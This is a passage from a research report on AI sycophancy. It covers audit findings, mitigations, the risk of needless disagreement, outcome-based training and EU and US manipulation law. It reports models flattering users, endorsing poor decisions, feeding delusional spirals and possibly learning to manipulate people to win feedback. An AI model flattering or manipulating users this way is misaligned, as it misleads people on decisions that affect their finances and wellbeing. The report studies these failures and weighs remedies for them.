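The improvement is large enough to be believable, but its exact size is uncertain. The judge, Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, was also one of the models tested. DeepSeek V3, a model from another company, agreed with 93.3% of its verdicts on whether a reply had challenged the user. The judge's finer ratings are less reliable, since they correlated only weakly (0.23) with human ratings. Those came from only five people, including Keough and members of Keough's family.

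A safety test that records only refusals would miss some of the sycophancy found in the audit. Nearly one reply in five technically refused or challenged the user but was still substantially sycophantic. For example, a model praised "the spirit of your protest" when a user wanted to claim 90% of a house as a home office for tax purposes. A company also can't assume that each new model will be better. Without special instructions, the average rating rose from 1.90 for Gemini 2.0 to 2.64 for Gemini 2.5, then fell to 2.01 for Gemini 3.0.

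Another approach is to rephrase users' statements as questions. The UK AI Security Institute found that models are less sycophantic when users ask questions than when they make statements, apparently because a statement suggests that the user is committed to a view. Rewriting statements as questions reduced sycophancy, and a two-step version of the rewriting reduced it most. Developers can ask for this rewriting in the standing instructions, and users can do it themselves. The bakery owner, for example, could ask how many customers a new bakery usually gets instead of telling the assistant that she expects 300 a day.

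The bakery owner might also do better to ask in a new chat with the memory turned off. MIT's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* reports that condensing what a model knows about someone into a profile increased agreement the most. In some models, even random text from artificial conversations increased it, so the length of a chat may matter as well as its content. These results also come from tests on models, and the effect varied with the context. Removing the profile can also make the advice worse, because the model no longer knows that she has two small children and no savings.

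### Whether the fixes cause needless disagreement

A model could pass most tests of sycophancy by contradicting everyone. Suppose 100 users each state a belief, and 80 of them are right. A model that agrees with everybody makes 20 mistakes. If a new instruction leads it to correct all 20 mistaken users but also to contradict 20 of the users who are right, it still makes 20 mistakes. On a test that included only the mistaken users, its score would rise from 0% to 100%.

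A stubborn model could do well on both Keough's audit and Anthropic's grading, even when the user had given it a good reason to change its mind. Every prompt in Keough's audit was designed to draw out a bad reply. Under the short instruction, nearly all the replies counted as refusing or challenging the user, including replies to people who wanted approval for a personal choice about how to live. Some of those choices may have been sensible. Anthropic's grader gave Claude credit for pushing back and for keeping its position when challenged.

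The wording of an instruction may affect this risk. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) uses two instructions as points of comparison. The milder instruction is to consider whether a claim is correct before agreeing and to point out problems gently. The stronger one is to value "useful disagreement" over the user's approval, to look for flawed assumptions and not to change an answer "merely because the user pushes back". The word "merely" lets the model change its answer when a user pushes back with evidence, which an instruction simply to stand firm would not.

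In theory, Shapira and colleagues' penalty for agreeing with users applies only when the user is wrong. But if the detector mistook a true belief for a false one, the penalty would also apply when the model agreed with a user who was right.

In the programming experiment in Section 6, the chatbot that corrected misconceptions still did well on questions that contained none. This is the most encouraging evidence, but the chatbot had a list of the planted mistakes. An assistant asked about someone's marriage has no such list, and a fair reply might be that it can't judge from one side of the story.

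### What users can do, and what slows them down

Some users have developed their own defences. Noshin and colleagues found Reddit users who gave ChatGPT a different persona or experimented with commanding and positive tones. These are users' reports, so they don't show whether the methods work.

Warnings seem to work better in Chandra and colleagues' simulations than in experiments with people. According to The Decoder, the researchers concluded that awareness campaigns would help but wouldn't eliminate delusional spirals. In the experiments, AI labels on advice about quarrels didn't clearly protect people, and neither did a warning and "Sponsored" labels on books.

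An assistant can help people tell good answers from bad ones by expressing doubt about particular answers, provided it does so mainly when those answers are likely to be wrong. A general warning can't do this because it applies to everything the assistant says. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from an invented AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right, apparently because they accepted fewer wrong answers. Such phrases would do little to reduce flattery if training had taught the assistant to sound sure whenever the user seemed sure.

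Designers can also make people think before they accept an answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several ways to do this with 199 people, including making them wait for the AI system's suggestion or decide for themselves before seeing it. People followed wrong suggestions less often than when the system explained its advice. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that protected them best, so a company that chose its design by user satisfaction would probably reject the most protective one. Thinking first may protect people less against flattery than against ordinary errors, because someone who has settled on a plan is more committed to it and gives the assistant a clearer opinion to agree with.

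Seeing outcomes has the strongest support from experiments with people. In Section 4, it taught people to discount an unreliable adviser, and in Section 3, ratings collected after a simulated outcome produced a more honest shopping assistant. Real outcomes are harder to obtain. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a position paper, proposes asking volunteers days or weeks later whether they regret a decision or have made progress towards a goal. Developers could first use the answers to evaluate a model and later, if the measures proved sound, to train it.

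Researchers describe three ways to train a model on how its conversations turn out for users. The method that takes the fewest resources is to score each reply for features that psychologists associate with wellbeing, such as helping someone consider another person's point of view. Researchers would first need to check that these features lead to better outcomes. Alternatively, a second model could learn to predict from an unfinished conversation how things will turn out. The method that takes the most resources is to compare whole conversations by their results and prefer those that people regret less.

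A user might ask an AI system repeatedly, over several weeks, whether someone is romantically interested in them. Telling the user not to overthink it may be a good reply once, but repeating it could keep them from facing the truth. People who rate each answer separately would not catch this problem.

Anderson and colleagues haven't built or tested such a system. They accept that follow-up answers would be noisy and incomplete, and that collecting them could intrude on people's privacy. A person's regret is an imperfect measure too, because a good decision can turn out badly. Still, even a rough measure of how the bakery did would be more useful than knowing precisely how much its owner enjoyed the chat.

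### Why a less flattering assistant may lose customers

Even an effective remedy may lose developers customers, because people in the experiments in Section 6 tended to prefer flattery. According to a summary in *Science* of the work by Cheng and colleagues, this preference gives developers an incentive to preserve sycophancy despite the risks. Sycophancy also harms people who aren't customers, such as a user's partner who never gets an apology.

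Anderson and colleagues add that companies have the wrong incentives. Charging by use and trying to keep customers both encourage longer conversations, even when the user would be better off ending the chat.

One proposal is for developers to keep the ordinary assistant unchanged and add a mode trained and tested for long-term wellbeing. Users could choose between a "concierge" that follows instructions, a "collaborator" that thinks with them and a "coach" that challenges them. The coach would briefly explain its objections in terms of the user's own goals, and the user could overrule it or switch it off.

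Nobody would have to use such an assistant, which is a fairly good answer to the objection that it would be paternalistic. But the people most attached to a flattering assistant are probably the least likely to choose a coach, and the bakery owner didn't know she needed one. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that defaults steer people, so the default they would leave in place is a concern. They also argue that new buttons and modes won't be enough if the underlying model is still being trained to win approval, because that training will keep counteracting them.

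Commercial pressure is most likely to discourage flattery where customers can see the results. Programmers soon discover when code doesn't run, and employers have little use for an assistant that praises faulty work. Public embarrassment can also help, as it did when OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days. Customers usually can't see the results of personal advice, so it makes sense to ask whether the law can do more.

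### The law on manipulation

The EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative systems since February 2025. Article 5 covers a system that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques and has either the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. Three further conditions set the threshold of harm:

- the technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision;
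- it must cause them to take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken;
- that decision must cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to.

A company can therefore break the law without intending to change anyone's behaviour. According to the Act's preamble, it need not intend the harm either, which can be to people's health or finances. The bakery owner's case might meet the last two conditions if she lost her savings on a lease she would have turned down after honest advice. As in Section 1, it is unclear whether flattery that nobody chose is "purposefully manipulative". Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, the ban can cover a system that learned to manipulate people because manipulation could earn it better human feedback, even if nobody intended this. But the guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means.

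A second ban in Article 5 covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. As with the first, the system must have the objective or effect of distorting their behaviour, and the harm must be significant, but this ban doesn't require a purposeful technique. It could apply to an assistant that learned to encourage harmful wishes in people with a mental disability. The listed vulnerabilities don't include gullibility alone or a recent divorce.

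American states have mostly passed narrower laws. In Texas, a law in force since January 2026 forbids people to develop or deploy an AI system with the intent to encourage self-harm, violence or crime. Because it requires intent, it would miss almost everything this report calls benign misalignment. Since November 2025, New York has required companies that offer AI companions to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users regularly that they aren't talking to a person. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, imposes similar duties, requires reminders for children to take a break, and lets people sue if they have been harmed.

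The rules on suicidal thoughts address some of the worst cases in Section 8. The reminders will probably do as little about flattery as the AI labels did. Dozens of attorneys general addressed flattery more directly in December 2025, when they wrote to leading AI companies to warn that sycophantic and delusional replies could break existing state laws and to call for independent audits.

The team that studied the chat logs of people with delusions wants lawmakers to go further (Stanford University, 2026). They propose treating chatbot alignment as a public health issue, with standards for flagging sensitive conversations, more openness about how companies tune their models for safety, and clear rules on what must happen when a user seems likely to hurt themselves or someone else. They also suggest that developers test models for a tendency to feed delusional spirals and perhaps add filters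 that detect harmful conversations. The researchers recognise that such filters would have to monitor some of the most private things people write.
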